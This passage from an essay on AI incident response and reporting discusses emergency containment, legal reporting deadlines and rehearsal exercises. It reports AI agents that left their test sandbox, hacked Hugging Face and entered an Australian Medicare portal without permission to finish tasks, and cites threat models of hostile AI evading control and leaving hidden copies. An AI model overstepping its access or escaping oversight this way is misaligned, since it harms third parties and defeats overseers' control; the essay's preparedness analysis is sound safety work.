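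An outside assessor could read the confidential parts of the plan and report whether the plan contains a trigger, an action and a deadline for each important claim in the safety case. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows that this kind of arrangement can protect secrets and still let the assessor explain what the public isn't seeing.

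## Emergency response and the duty to report

A developer can end most failures of a safety case by restricting or withdrawing the model. An emergency is a failure in which harm is under way or imminent, or which the developer can no longer end alone. The invented company's jailbreak invalidates its safety case as soon as it appears, but it becomes an emergency only when, say, the company sees someone using it to attack a hospital's network. If thieves copy the model's weights, the emergency begins at once, even if they haven't used them, because nothing the company does on its own servers can remove their copy.

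In both examples the company needs help from outsiders, who can't act until the company tells them what has happened. It will have to tell them while it still knows very little.

### The first hours and days

The developer should first confirm that its model is involved and that the danger is real. It doesn't need to know the cause yet. The first report may come from a victim who doesn't know that an AI model was involved, so the developer should search its records whenever it hears of an attack that its models could have carried out.

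Next, the developer contains the harm. If the system is an agent, the developer stops its unfinished tasks and cancels its access keys, as in a rollback. But the agent may have left programs running on other people's computers. Entering those systems to clean up without permission would be a second intrusion, so the developer has to ask the owners.

The developer also has to preserve evidence, including records of what the model did and the exact weights, instructions and tools in use at the time. Without that evidence, it may never find the cause, and it can't tell victims what the model took. Many systems delete old records automatically, so someone has to turn the deletion off.

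People affected by the failure can often limit the damage themselves, for example by changing passwords or taking a system offline. The developer should tell them when the activity happened, which systems it reached, what is still unknown and whom to call, and should keep trying until a person confirms receipt. The developer also has to notify the authorities, since a victim may not pass the warning on, and an agency that hears from several victims may notice a pattern.

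Throughout the response, the developer should keep one dated account of the incident that separates what people have observed from what they suspect. Otherwise its engineers, lawyers and press officers may each give out a different version. When the account changes, the developer should send the correction to everyone who received the earlier version.

### When containment destroys evidence

The fastest way to stop a rogue agent is often to switch off the computer it runs on. But this erases the computer's working memory, which may hold the only trace of what the agent was doing. Reinstalling clean software can overwrite the files the agent changed. Locking out a human attacker alerts them, and they may then delete other traces or move to a new account.

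The developer can often avoid this choice by disconnecting the machine from every network but leaving the power on. An agent that can't send or receive anything can do little harm to outsiders, and engineers can then copy the memory and disks. This works only if the engineers have the tools and permission to do it at any hour.

When a company must choose between preserving evidence and stopping the harm, the choice should depend on how much harm the delay could cause. Suppose the invented company needs three hours to copy evidence before it closes off the jailbreak. At 9.8 extra harms a year, the delay adds about 0.003 expected harms, or roughly 1% of the 0.3 the company can accept, and the evidence is probably worth that. If one harm in ten would be catastrophic, the company has only 2.6 hours in total, so it should close off the jailbreak first, even though it may never learn who used it.

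### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face therefore spent the first days of the emergency without help from OpenAI, which could have explained the attack.

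thezvi argues in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that the model wasn't working hard to hide from OpenAI, and that OpenAI didn't look. He quotes a statement by Harry Booth that OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. If so, OpenAI left models unmonitored while testing them without their usual safeguards.

OpenAI also had a warning. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) describes the company's technical report of 26 August, which says that models under test had reached the open internet by 26 May, 46 days before the attack, and that an internal team noticed. Staff had confirmed a failure of containment. OpenAI still let the evaluation run, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company conceded that,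 with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A model leaving its sandbox seems as clear a reason to stop a test as any, so a written trigger might have made the difference.

OpenAI at first understood the attack mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Engineers can close a hole in a sandbox, but if the problem is the model's behaviour, the model may have done something similar elsewhere, so the developer also has to search through the model's other work. OpenAI began such a search after the attack and found that its models had been active on Australian government websites a month earlier.

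### The 84-day delay in Australia

On 18 June, a model that OpenAI used only internally was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. When it had trouble finding the figures, it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The model retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen anyone's medical records, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

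Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed. The agency Services Australia runs the portal.

| Stage | Completed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the activity in its records | 12 August at the latest | Up to 55 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | At least 29 days |
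| Services Australia's security staff see the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 19 September | 4 days |

OpenAI could find the activity only because it had kept the records. If it had deleted them after 30 days, none would have been left by August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now reviewing tests going back to November 2025. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the search costs more than US$500,000 a day and uses about 7,000 specialised chips. Few smaller developers could afford such a search, which is a good reason to monitor agents while they work.

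Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. This caution is understandable, because a mistaken warning wastes people's time and may cause alarm. But an early message saying which website the model had entered, and when, would have let Services Australia begin checking its own records. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach by itself. Until the agency took the portal offline, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

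The extra time also didn't produce an accurate account. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords or access keys. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this and added that there was no evidence the model had accessed any data, although the email had said that the model read parts of internal files. On 28 September, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) as part of its apology, and IT-Online reports that the company now listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information. Partial information is safer if the developer also lists what it has not yet checked.

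OpenAI also sent the message to the wrong place, a public address for security tips that the agency checked once a day and that attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. Sam Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the formal notice, according to a repost on HeadTopics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The repost doesn't say whether Altman knew of the breach then, but a company that can arrange such a meeting can also phone the government's cybersecurity staff. The government was slow too. Its staff graded the incident as low impact, and news of it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office after the message arrived.

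On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour. According to Tom's Hardware, the framework puts cases that affect outsiders on what OpenAI calls a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying publication makes sense while a victim repairs a weakness that others could exploit. Security is also a reason to tell the victim quickly, so a plan needs separate deadlines for private warnings and public announcements.

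OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations by 25 September, including some whose security controls its models may have bypassed, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*. By the October hearing, the total had passed 100. Kwon said the company would now notify those affected immediately and send regular updates. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and flagged it for staff review, which would have avoided most of the first 55 days of delay.

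### What researchers recommend for a loss of control

A year before these disclosures, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) described several of the gaps that made them so slow. The report, written for RAND, an American research institute, covers failures in which human oversight doesn't adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results.

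The RAND report found no consensus about which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most for detecting one. Developers do most of the testing and monitoring, and independent evaluators check little of it. The report also found that companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and no clear thresholds for when an incident should start an emergency response. It warned that firewalls and similar containment tools may not be enough, especially if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

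OpenAI's cases support the first two findings. Only OpenAI had the records linking its models to the victims, and its staff let a test continue after seeing models leave the sandbox. The cases provide less evidence about containment, because the activity at Hugging Face had ended a week before OpenAI traced it.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They want developers to write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly, and prepare containment measures that are quick and flexible. They want governments to consider mandatory reporting, track large computing resources, and provide reporting channels and legal protection for employees who report problems. The escalation procedures look most urgent, and a developer can write them before governments agree on a definition.

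Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, deals with much larger disasters, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan can't help, so he recommends preparing infrastructure beforehand to keep it possible, for example with shutdown controls at power plants that only people can operate. For the costly cases, he sorts responses into three classes of severity:

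| Class | If the AI is working against people | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, checkpoints where a person must approve |
| 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency limits on computing |
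| 2 | Shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns in several countries, disconnection of infrastructure across borders |

Hostile systems and accidents call for different responses. A hostile system adapts to each countermeasure, so Gruetzemacher wants authorities to escalate until they have verified that it is contained. An accident, such as many agents competing for the same resource too fast for people to intervene, stops when the connection between the agents is broken. Automatic circuit breakers suit such accidents well, much like those that halt trading on stock exchanges in a crash.

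On the first day, it may be hard to tell a hostile system from one that gets around its limits to complete a task. OpenAI's agents got around their limits, as a hostile system would, but OpenAI says they did so to complete a task. The difference hardly matters at Class 0, because isolating the system is sensible in either case. Class 0 also covers roughly what a developer can do by itself. The higher classes require governments, so the developer's plan should name the officials to call and the technical facts they would need.

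Gruetzemacher also insists on removing the threat before relaxing containment, because a hostile system might have left dormant copies on other machines. A developer should likewise look for leftover copies and programs before it reconnects anything.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification aside and argues that a response should still function when both work poorly. That is plausible for a kill switch, which does little harm if used by mistake, but much less plausible for Class 2. He acknowledges that losing power could affect life support for enormous numbers of people, so a shutdown triggered by a false alarm could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. His suggestion of strengthening food, medicine and power supplies first is more convincing, since it would reduce the harm from a shutdown whether or not the alarm was real.

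### When the model can't be recalled

If a model's weights are public or stolen, much of the developer's plan becomes useless. The developer can restrict, roll back or withdraw its own service, but this has no effect on copies, and attackers will use those instead. The developer's monitoring doesn't cover the copies, so its indicators may look normal while the harm grows. The plan's conditions for returning the model to service don't apply to copies that remain in use.

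The developer can still study the model, which becomes more important because everyone else needs to know what the copies can do. The developer's contacts with authorities and procedures for issuing warnings also remain useful.

Sites that host models can remove copies, which stops new downloads from those sites but doesn't affect people who already have one. Cloud companies can refuse to run the model. Most people would have to rent the many expensive chips a frontier model needs, but a cloud company may not know what its customers are running and may have promised not to look. These measures do little against a foreign intelligence service that has stolen the weights and owns enough chips to run them.

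Likely targets can protect themselves if the developer warns them in time. If a model has dangerous cyber abilities, the developer could let software makers use its own copy of the model to find flaws before attackers do. If a model helps with biological weapons, the developer could warn companies that make DNA to order, so that they screen requests more strictly. It should warn these defenders privately before making a public announcement, which would also reach attackers. Defenders may have little time to act. According to HeadTopics, Tony Burke, the Australian home affairs minister, said that the time between detection of a software weakness and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is even roughly right, a warning that sits unread for 36 hours may come too late to help.

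Suppose thieves post the invented company's weights online and users strip out the safeguards. If there are still 2,000 serious attempts a year, all of them now get through, and the company expects 2,000 × 1 × 0.1 = 200 serious harms a year. Suppose hosts and cloud companies then stop 60% of the attempts, and warnings allow targets to prevent three quarters of the harm from the rest. That leaves 2,000 × 0.4 × 0.025 = 20 serious harms a year, which is 40 times the company's ceiling. The company can't restore its safety case this way, but its efforts prevent 180 serious harms a year. A company that publishes weights deliberately should make these arrangements beforehand and consider whether it can accept the remaining harm.

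### Who must report, and how fast

Three sets of rules give developers deadlines for telling public authorities about incidents:

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that have signed its safety chapter | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
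| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

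Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", even if they haven't signed the Code of Practice. Providers that follow the Code also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The deadlines start when the developer learns enough about an incident, not when the incident happens. Under the Code, the deadline starts once the developer knows that its model was involved. New York's can start earlier, once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

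If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare incident, and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 15 August, 58 days after the breach. A five-day limit would have required a report within 60 days of the breach, and a 15-day limit within 70. The actual report came after 84 days. No reporting deadline would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI found the activity. A developer that monitors less carefully gets more time before it must report, so these rules need to be combined with a duty to monitor.

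These reporting duties may not have applied at all. Constantin notes that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blamed for the Hugging Face attack, because the AI Act mainly concerns models placed on the European market and OpenAI used that one only internally. However, Metz and Stone report that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public, also took part, so it's unclear whether the rules apply. In California, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking, though not against its own controls, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it was such a test.

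The public also could not easily tell whom OpenAI had informed. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that on 23 July the FBI declined to comment on the attack. All three sets of rules direct the report to an authority, so a developer could meet every deadline without telling the victim. Data-protection laws may require the developer to warn the victim, but a contingency plan should include that warning whether or not they do.

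### Failures that harm nobody

A safety case can fail long before anyone is hurt, when a report would be most useful. On a plain reading, the rules treat such failures at the invented company like this:

| What happens, with no known harm | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak raises the pass rate to 5% | Update the report on the model's risks | No incident report |
| The company finds that its safeguard tests were worthless | Update the report on the model's risks | No incident report |
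| Thieves copy the weights | Report within 5 days | No incident report |
| The model deceives staff to escape monitoring in ordinary use | Update the report, or report an incident if it amounts to a serious breach | Report within 15 days if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe |

The company would usually have no duty to report the failure as an incident. The EU Code comes closest to imposing one. It requires a developer to update its report on a model when something has materially undermined the developer's reasons for accepting the risk, and to give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming the update. But the Code allows a reasonable time to prepare the update, so the office might not hear of an 11-day emergency until it had ended.

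New York's original RAISE bill defined safety incidents more broadly. It included any critical failure of technical or administrative controls if the failure gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, which would have covered many invalidated safety cases. The amended law follows California's narrower definition.

It would be reasonable to require a developer to make a confidential report whenever it restricts or withdraws a model because it can no longer support the top claim of its safety case. The invented company's weekly tests would cause a false report of this kind about once every four years, but an agency might also learn that the same jailbreak works on three other companies' models. A duty to report every doubt would be a mistake, because officials would receive more alerts than they could read and developers would have a reason to test less.

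### Australia's response

Australia has begun to consider reports of this kind. The government commissioned a rapid review of the Medicare incident in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. It released the recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). So outsiders can't check how the review explained the delay. The government called the disclosure inadequate in its statement, although Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the incident as minor in terms of personal privacy.

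One recommendation is that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour. Another suggests protecting developers that report near misses, along the lines of existing rules that limit how agencies may use information about a cyberattack. The recommendations don't create a reporting duty or set a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, together with a dedicated regulator. Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

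The review also asks officials to explore a criminal offence for a company that develops a harmful model and doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. OpenAI won't face criminal penalties for the Medicare incident. According to HeadTopics, the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that no investigation had begun because nobody had formally reported a crime. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, since the companies are too rich for fines to deter them.

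Criminal liability might make executives take monitoring more seriously, but it could also make them slower to admit what they find. OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident in its own records, and Services Australia might otherwise never have known. A law that punished a failure equally whether or not the company reported it would give developers a reason not to report failures. Protection for prompt reports would reduce that risk, provided it didn't excuse a company that had ignored earlier warnings.

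## Rehearsing the plan

OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare breach to the wrong address at Services Australia. A mistake like this can go unnoticed in a written plan for years. In a rehearsal, someone tries to reach the agency, gets no answer, and corrects the contact list while nobody is in danger.

### Kinds of rehearsal

*Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between exercises and tests. In an exercise, people respond to an invented emergency without using the systems that customers depend on. In a test, staff check whether equipment works, if possible on the systems in daily use. A live drill, in which engineers carry out the response on real systems, is therefore a test.

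| Rehearsal | What people do | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading through the plan | Learn their roles and check the text | Missing steps, outdated names | Whether anyone would follow the plan under pressure |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through an invented emergency | Disputes about authority, gaps in the contact list | Whether a rollback works |
| Functional exercise | Do their jobs in a simulated setting, in roughly real time | How long decisions and handovers take | How the real service behaves with millions of users |
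| Live drill | Carry out the response on real systems | Whether the switch works, and how fast | Whether staff would have noticed the danger and decided to act |
| Unannounced drill | Respond without knowing that it is a rehearsal | Whether staff notice an alarm and answer the phone | How they would handle steps too risky to try this way |

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents a scenario and asks the participants what they would do. It usually takes only two to eight hours. Grance and colleagues recommend separate exercises for senior managers and technical staff, followed by a joint one. They also prefer short scenarios, because participants tend to argue about the details of long ones. The invented company might discover during an exercise that its head of sales thinks a withdrawal needs her approval. But a discussion doesn't test whether the plan's steps work, so everyone could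 agree to restore last spring's model without knowing that an engineer had deleted it.

A functional exercise adds time pressure. Controllers send the participants messages on a schedule, and other staff play the outsiders who would be involved. In one example from the NIST guide, participants learn that a vehicle carrying backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. A functional exercise can last from several hours to several days. In its pamphlet on emergency plans for dams (*EP 1110-2-13*), the US Army Corps of Engineers schedules a tabletop exercise every year and a functional one every four years.

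The word "drill" can describe something much smaller than a rehearsal of the whole plan. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), defines a drill as a supervised activity that usually checks one function in one agency. A developer that announces a successful drill may have withdrawn a model worldwide, or it may only have checked that its pagers work.

Unannounced drills test alertness best, but they can cause accidents. On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency ran one during a shift change. An employee believed a missile was really coming and sent a warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had no procedure for cancelling a false alert. A developer should therefore block participants from taking steps that can't be reversed, and have someone who knows about the drill ready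 to stop it.

### Nuclear emergency exercises

Operators of American nuclear plants must rehearse their emergency plans with the surrounding authorities, and FEMA grades the result. According to the NRC's *Emergency Exercise Schedule*, operators take part in evaluated exercises every two years with state, tribal, county and local emergency agencies. NRC staff typically join four full-scale exercises a year. Federal rules in the eCFR reserve the term "full participation" for exercises with enough state and local staff to show that they could carry out the response the simulated accident requires.

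FEMA scheduled one of these exercises for 18 November 2025 at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, to assess how state and local governments would protect people within ten miles. According to HSToday's *FEMA to Assess Pennsylvania’s Emergency Response Readiness in Nuclear Exercise at Limerick*, FEMA planned to present preliminary findings at a public meeting three days later, send its evaluation to the NRC within 90 days for use in licensing decisions, and publish the final report after about 120 days.

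If an exercise reveals a deficiency, FEMA may require a remedial exercise to show that the authorities have corrected it, under rules that CustomsMobile reproduces. If the NRC finds that preparedness no longer gives reasonable assurance of protecting the public, and the deficiencies remain after four months, it has to consider shutting down the reactor. A reactor's permission to operate therefore depends partly on its emergency plan working. No AI developer is known to have made a similar rule for itself, although a company could easily promise not to release its next model before passing an exercise.

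How often to rehearse is open to dispute. In 1992 the Virginia Electric Power Company asked the NRC to let plants exercise their own plans every two years instead of annually. According to the NRC's summary (1996), the company argued that the annual exercise used a lot of resources and was of marginal importance to safety. A rule in the Federal Register (2005) sets the interval at two years. That is far too long for AI developers, whose models, managers and cloud partners may all have changed by then. Developers should rehearse before each major release, and again when the plan or the people in it change.

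Smaller checks can be done more often. Rules on spent-fuel storage, available from FindLaw, require operators to check and update the phone numbers of outside emergency organisations twice a year. Such a check takes little time and might have saved OpenAI and Services Australia more than a day.

The nuclear requirements may soon change. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that an executive order directs the NRC to complete a "wholesale revision" of its regulations.

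### Deliberate outages in software

Some large software companies rehearse by deliberately disrupting their own services. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Netflix later practised moving all its traffic out of a region. Google has held company-wide disaster exercises since 2006. Some of these simulate the loss of people as well as machines, for example by assuming that an earthquake has cut off the company's Californian headquarters, so staff elsewhere have to make the decisions.

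Frequent tests also provide much better statistical evidence. To be 95% confident that a response works at least nine times out of ten, a company needs 29 successes in a row. That would take 58 years with one exercise every two years, but about seven months with weekly tests, provided the system stays much the same. An AI developer could move a small share of its traffic to the previous model every week and save the large exercises for decisions that involve many people.

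A model with a serious jailbreak seems to work normally, unlike a broken server, which stops answering. Switching to the old model every week therefore shows that the rollback works, but not that anyone would order it in time.

### Whether exercises improve real responses

Most research on whether rehearsals work is weak. In 2017, Skryabina and colleagues reviewed studies of health emergency exercises and found much more evidence about participants' knowledge and confidence after an exercise than about their performance in a real emergency. People can enjoy an exercise and leave feeling well prepared even if the plan won't work.

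One of the best studies comes from a maternity hospital in Bristol, England. Draycott and colleagues (2008) looked at births in which the baby's shoulders became stuck, an emergency that staff have only minutes to resolve. The hospital had begun training its maternity staff every year with a mannequin. The share of babies injured in such births fell from 9.3% of 324 births before the training to 2.3% of 262 births afterwards.

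This is strong evidence by the standards of the field because the researchers measured harm in real emergencies. But they compared one hospital before and after the change, so other improvements in care may account for part of the drop. The training also taught a physical skill for an emergency that the hospital saw dozens of times a year. A developer may withdraw a major model once every several years, and each withdrawal will be different.

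Evidence about rarer emergencies consists mostly of individual cases. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in September 2015, Netflix suffered only a brief disruption, which it credited to having practiced moving traffic between regions. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from Netflix itself, and nobody knows how the company would have done without the practice.

In July 2004, officials spent several days rehearsing their response to Hurricane Pam, an invented storm that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, and the response was still disastrous. The officials had correctly identified many of the problems during the exercise but had not finished addressing them. An exercise reduces risk only if someone has the time, money and authority to fix the problems it reveals.

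### What AI developers have rehearsed

The Future of Life Institute has asked AI companies which of five emergency measures they have in place:

- a worldwide rollback within 12 hours, which the company has tested in the past year
- a way to tighten safeguards or restrict abilities worldwide, also tested in the past year
- at least one "full live emergency response drill/simulation" in the past year
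- a written emergency plan with a threshold, a named commander and a duty roster for all hours
- round-the-clock contacts with government agencies for particular risks

Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, has given the most complete answers. It claimed every measure except the drill in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (July 2025). It claimed all five in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) and again in July 2026.

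These are Z.ai's own statements. It gave no date, scenario or result for the drill, and the Future of Life Institute noted that the company had not disclosed a formal plan. The survey's wording would also let a company count a simulation that never touched its real service. Z.ai also publishes the weights of many of its models, and a rollback doesn't change the copies other people have downloaded. Still, Z.ai's claim is definite enough for an outside assessor to check.

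OpenAI answered in its own words in all three surveys. It said it could roll back models and restrict their functions worldwide, and that it had incident plans, response leads and on-call staff, but it did not mention a drill. As evidence, it cited its rollback of the GPT-4o update in April 2025. That is better than a drill in one respect, because it involved real users. But the rollback took about 24 hours, twice the survey's limit, and was more than a year old when OpenAI cited it again in July 2026. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's own limit for acceptable risk.

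The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not answer the July 2025 survey. In the two later surveys, Anthropic referred readers to its published policies without claiming any of the five measures. It withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, shortly after the institute stopped collecting evidence for that year's index. The withdrawal is better evidence than a drill would be that Anthropic can cut off access to a model. However, the government made the decision, so the withdrawal didn't test whether Anthropic would recognise a failure and act on it by itself.

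xAI claimed a tested rollback and a tested restriction in July 2025, but it did not take part in the 2026 survey. Google DeepMind and Meta did take part, though the published table shows no answer from either to this question.

Governments have begun to hold exercises too. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other agencies. In January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information about such incidents, which drew on the exercises. The exercises mainly covered how to cooperate in response to cyberattacks. Withdrawing a widely used model would raise other questions, such as which of the hospitals using it need help first.

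### A sample exercise

The invented company holds a functional exercise lasting up to a day. Its staff practise on a copy of the service that has no real users. A partner cloud company that sells the model and a hospital that uses it to sort patients' messages agree to take part. Only the exercise director and a few controllers know the scenario.

The rehearsal uses the jailbreak that gets 5% of attempts past the safeguards, in the version where one harm in 100 would be catastrophic. The time budget is one day, so the company follows an urgent procedure instead of its ordinary three-day deadline for a restriction. Attackers have already used the jailbreak for six hours when the first report arrives, which leaves 18 hours.

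| Hours after first report | Message | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Friday, 4 p.m.) | A researcher reports a jailbreak to the company's public address | Open a case and try to reproduce it |
| 0.5 | A customer forwards a post showing that people have used the jailbreak since 10 a.m. | Subtract the six lost hours from the time budget |
| 1.5 | Controllers supply a test result: 5 of 100 attempts succeeded | Limit the model to vetted customers |
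| 3.5 | Attackers are using stolen accounts of vetted customers, and the executive in charge is on a flight | Pass authority to a deputy after 15 minutes and order a withdrawal |
| When staff order the withdrawal | The partner cloud is still serving the model | Reach its duty engineer and confirm the shutdown |
| When staff order the withdrawal | The hospital says it can't manage without the model | Start its fallback or approve a short exemption |
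| 16 | An automated system has put the withdrawn model back in one region | Remove the model and block it |

The company sets the pass criteria before the exercise, as Grance and colleagues recommend, so nobody can adjust them to fit the result. Here is how it might do:

| Step | Deadline, in hours after first report | Completed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the jailbreak | 2 | 1.5 | Pass |
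| Restrict the model | 4 | 3 | Pass |
| Order the withdrawal | 4.5 | 6 | Fail |
| End access on the company's own service | 7 | 8 | Fail |
| Move the hospital to its fallback | 12 | 10 | Pass |
| End access through the partner cloud | 12 | 21 | Fail |
| Remove the reinstalled model | 17 | 16.5 | Pass |

The deputy answered her phone at once, but her account no longer had permission to order a withdrawal, and restoring that permission took more than two hours. This also delayed the shutdown of the company's own service. At the cloud company, the named contact had left his job, so the staff had to go through an ordinary support queue, and the model stayed available for 15 hours after the order. Including the six hours before the first report, attackers would have had 27 hours, three more than the budget allows.

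The hospital needed a two-hour exemption after the main shutdown because it couldn't call in enough nurses any sooner.

The company then changes its plan. Every deputy now uses her emergency permissions once a month on the copy of the service. Staff will warn the cloud company as soon as they reproduce a jailbreak, without waiting for the order to withdraw. In this scenario, they would give the warning 1.5 hours after the first report, so even if the cloud company again took 15 hours, access would end after 16.5 hours, within the 18 available. The company also asks for a direct line to the cloud company's duty engineers and, when the contract comes up for renewal, a switch that it can operate itself.

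The failed exercise also invalidates the safety case if the case assumes that the company can withdraw the model everywhere within 18 hours. Although the jailbreak was imaginary, the exercise gave evidence that the company can't meet that deadline. Until the company passes a repeat exercise, it should stop offering the model's most dangerous abilities through that cloud partner or show that it can meet the deadline another way.

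### Objections to rehearsal

Rehearsed emergencies may be too tidy. The scenario's writers know what is wrong with the model and make sure that participants get the clues, whereas in July 2026 Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it. A company can reduce this problem by keeping the scenario secret from participants, as the spent-fuel rules require for most of them, and by including false reports, contradictory test results and mistakes from real incidents. People who have never worked on the plan may think of failures that its writers missed. But no scenario will contain a failure that nobody has imagined, so passing an exercise can't show that a company is ready for everything.

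Live drills can also disrupt users, which is a serious objection where hospitals or emergency services depend on the model. The company can start with a small drill at a quiet time of day and exempt essential customers at first. If a day of withdrawal is as bad as ten days of mild restriction, as the company assumed earlier, then withdrawing the model from 1% of users for an hour would be about as bad as six minutes of mild restriction for everyone.

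A test on 1% of users may miss faults that appear only at full scale, such as the flood of repeated login attempts that slowed one of OpenAI's recoveries. The company should therefore expand the test in steps, perhaps to 10% of users and then to a whole region, and be ready to stop if users have trouble. If it is unwilling to try this at a quiet time with its engineers standing by, it has little reason to expect the withdrawal to go well in an emergency.

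A company that grades its own exercise may still make it too easy to pass. It can choose an easy scenario, set generous deadlines and describe a failure as a learning opportunity. Written criteria and an evaluator from another department both help. The spent-fuel rules require critics who aren't directly responsible for conducting the exercise, but an AI company's employees would still share an interest in a good result.

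An outside assessor would be more credible. The organisations that began examining OpenAI's safety work in November 2026 could watch an exercise and publish how long each step took. The assessor should also choose the date and at least some of the messages, because otherwise the company could practise for the exercise beforehand.
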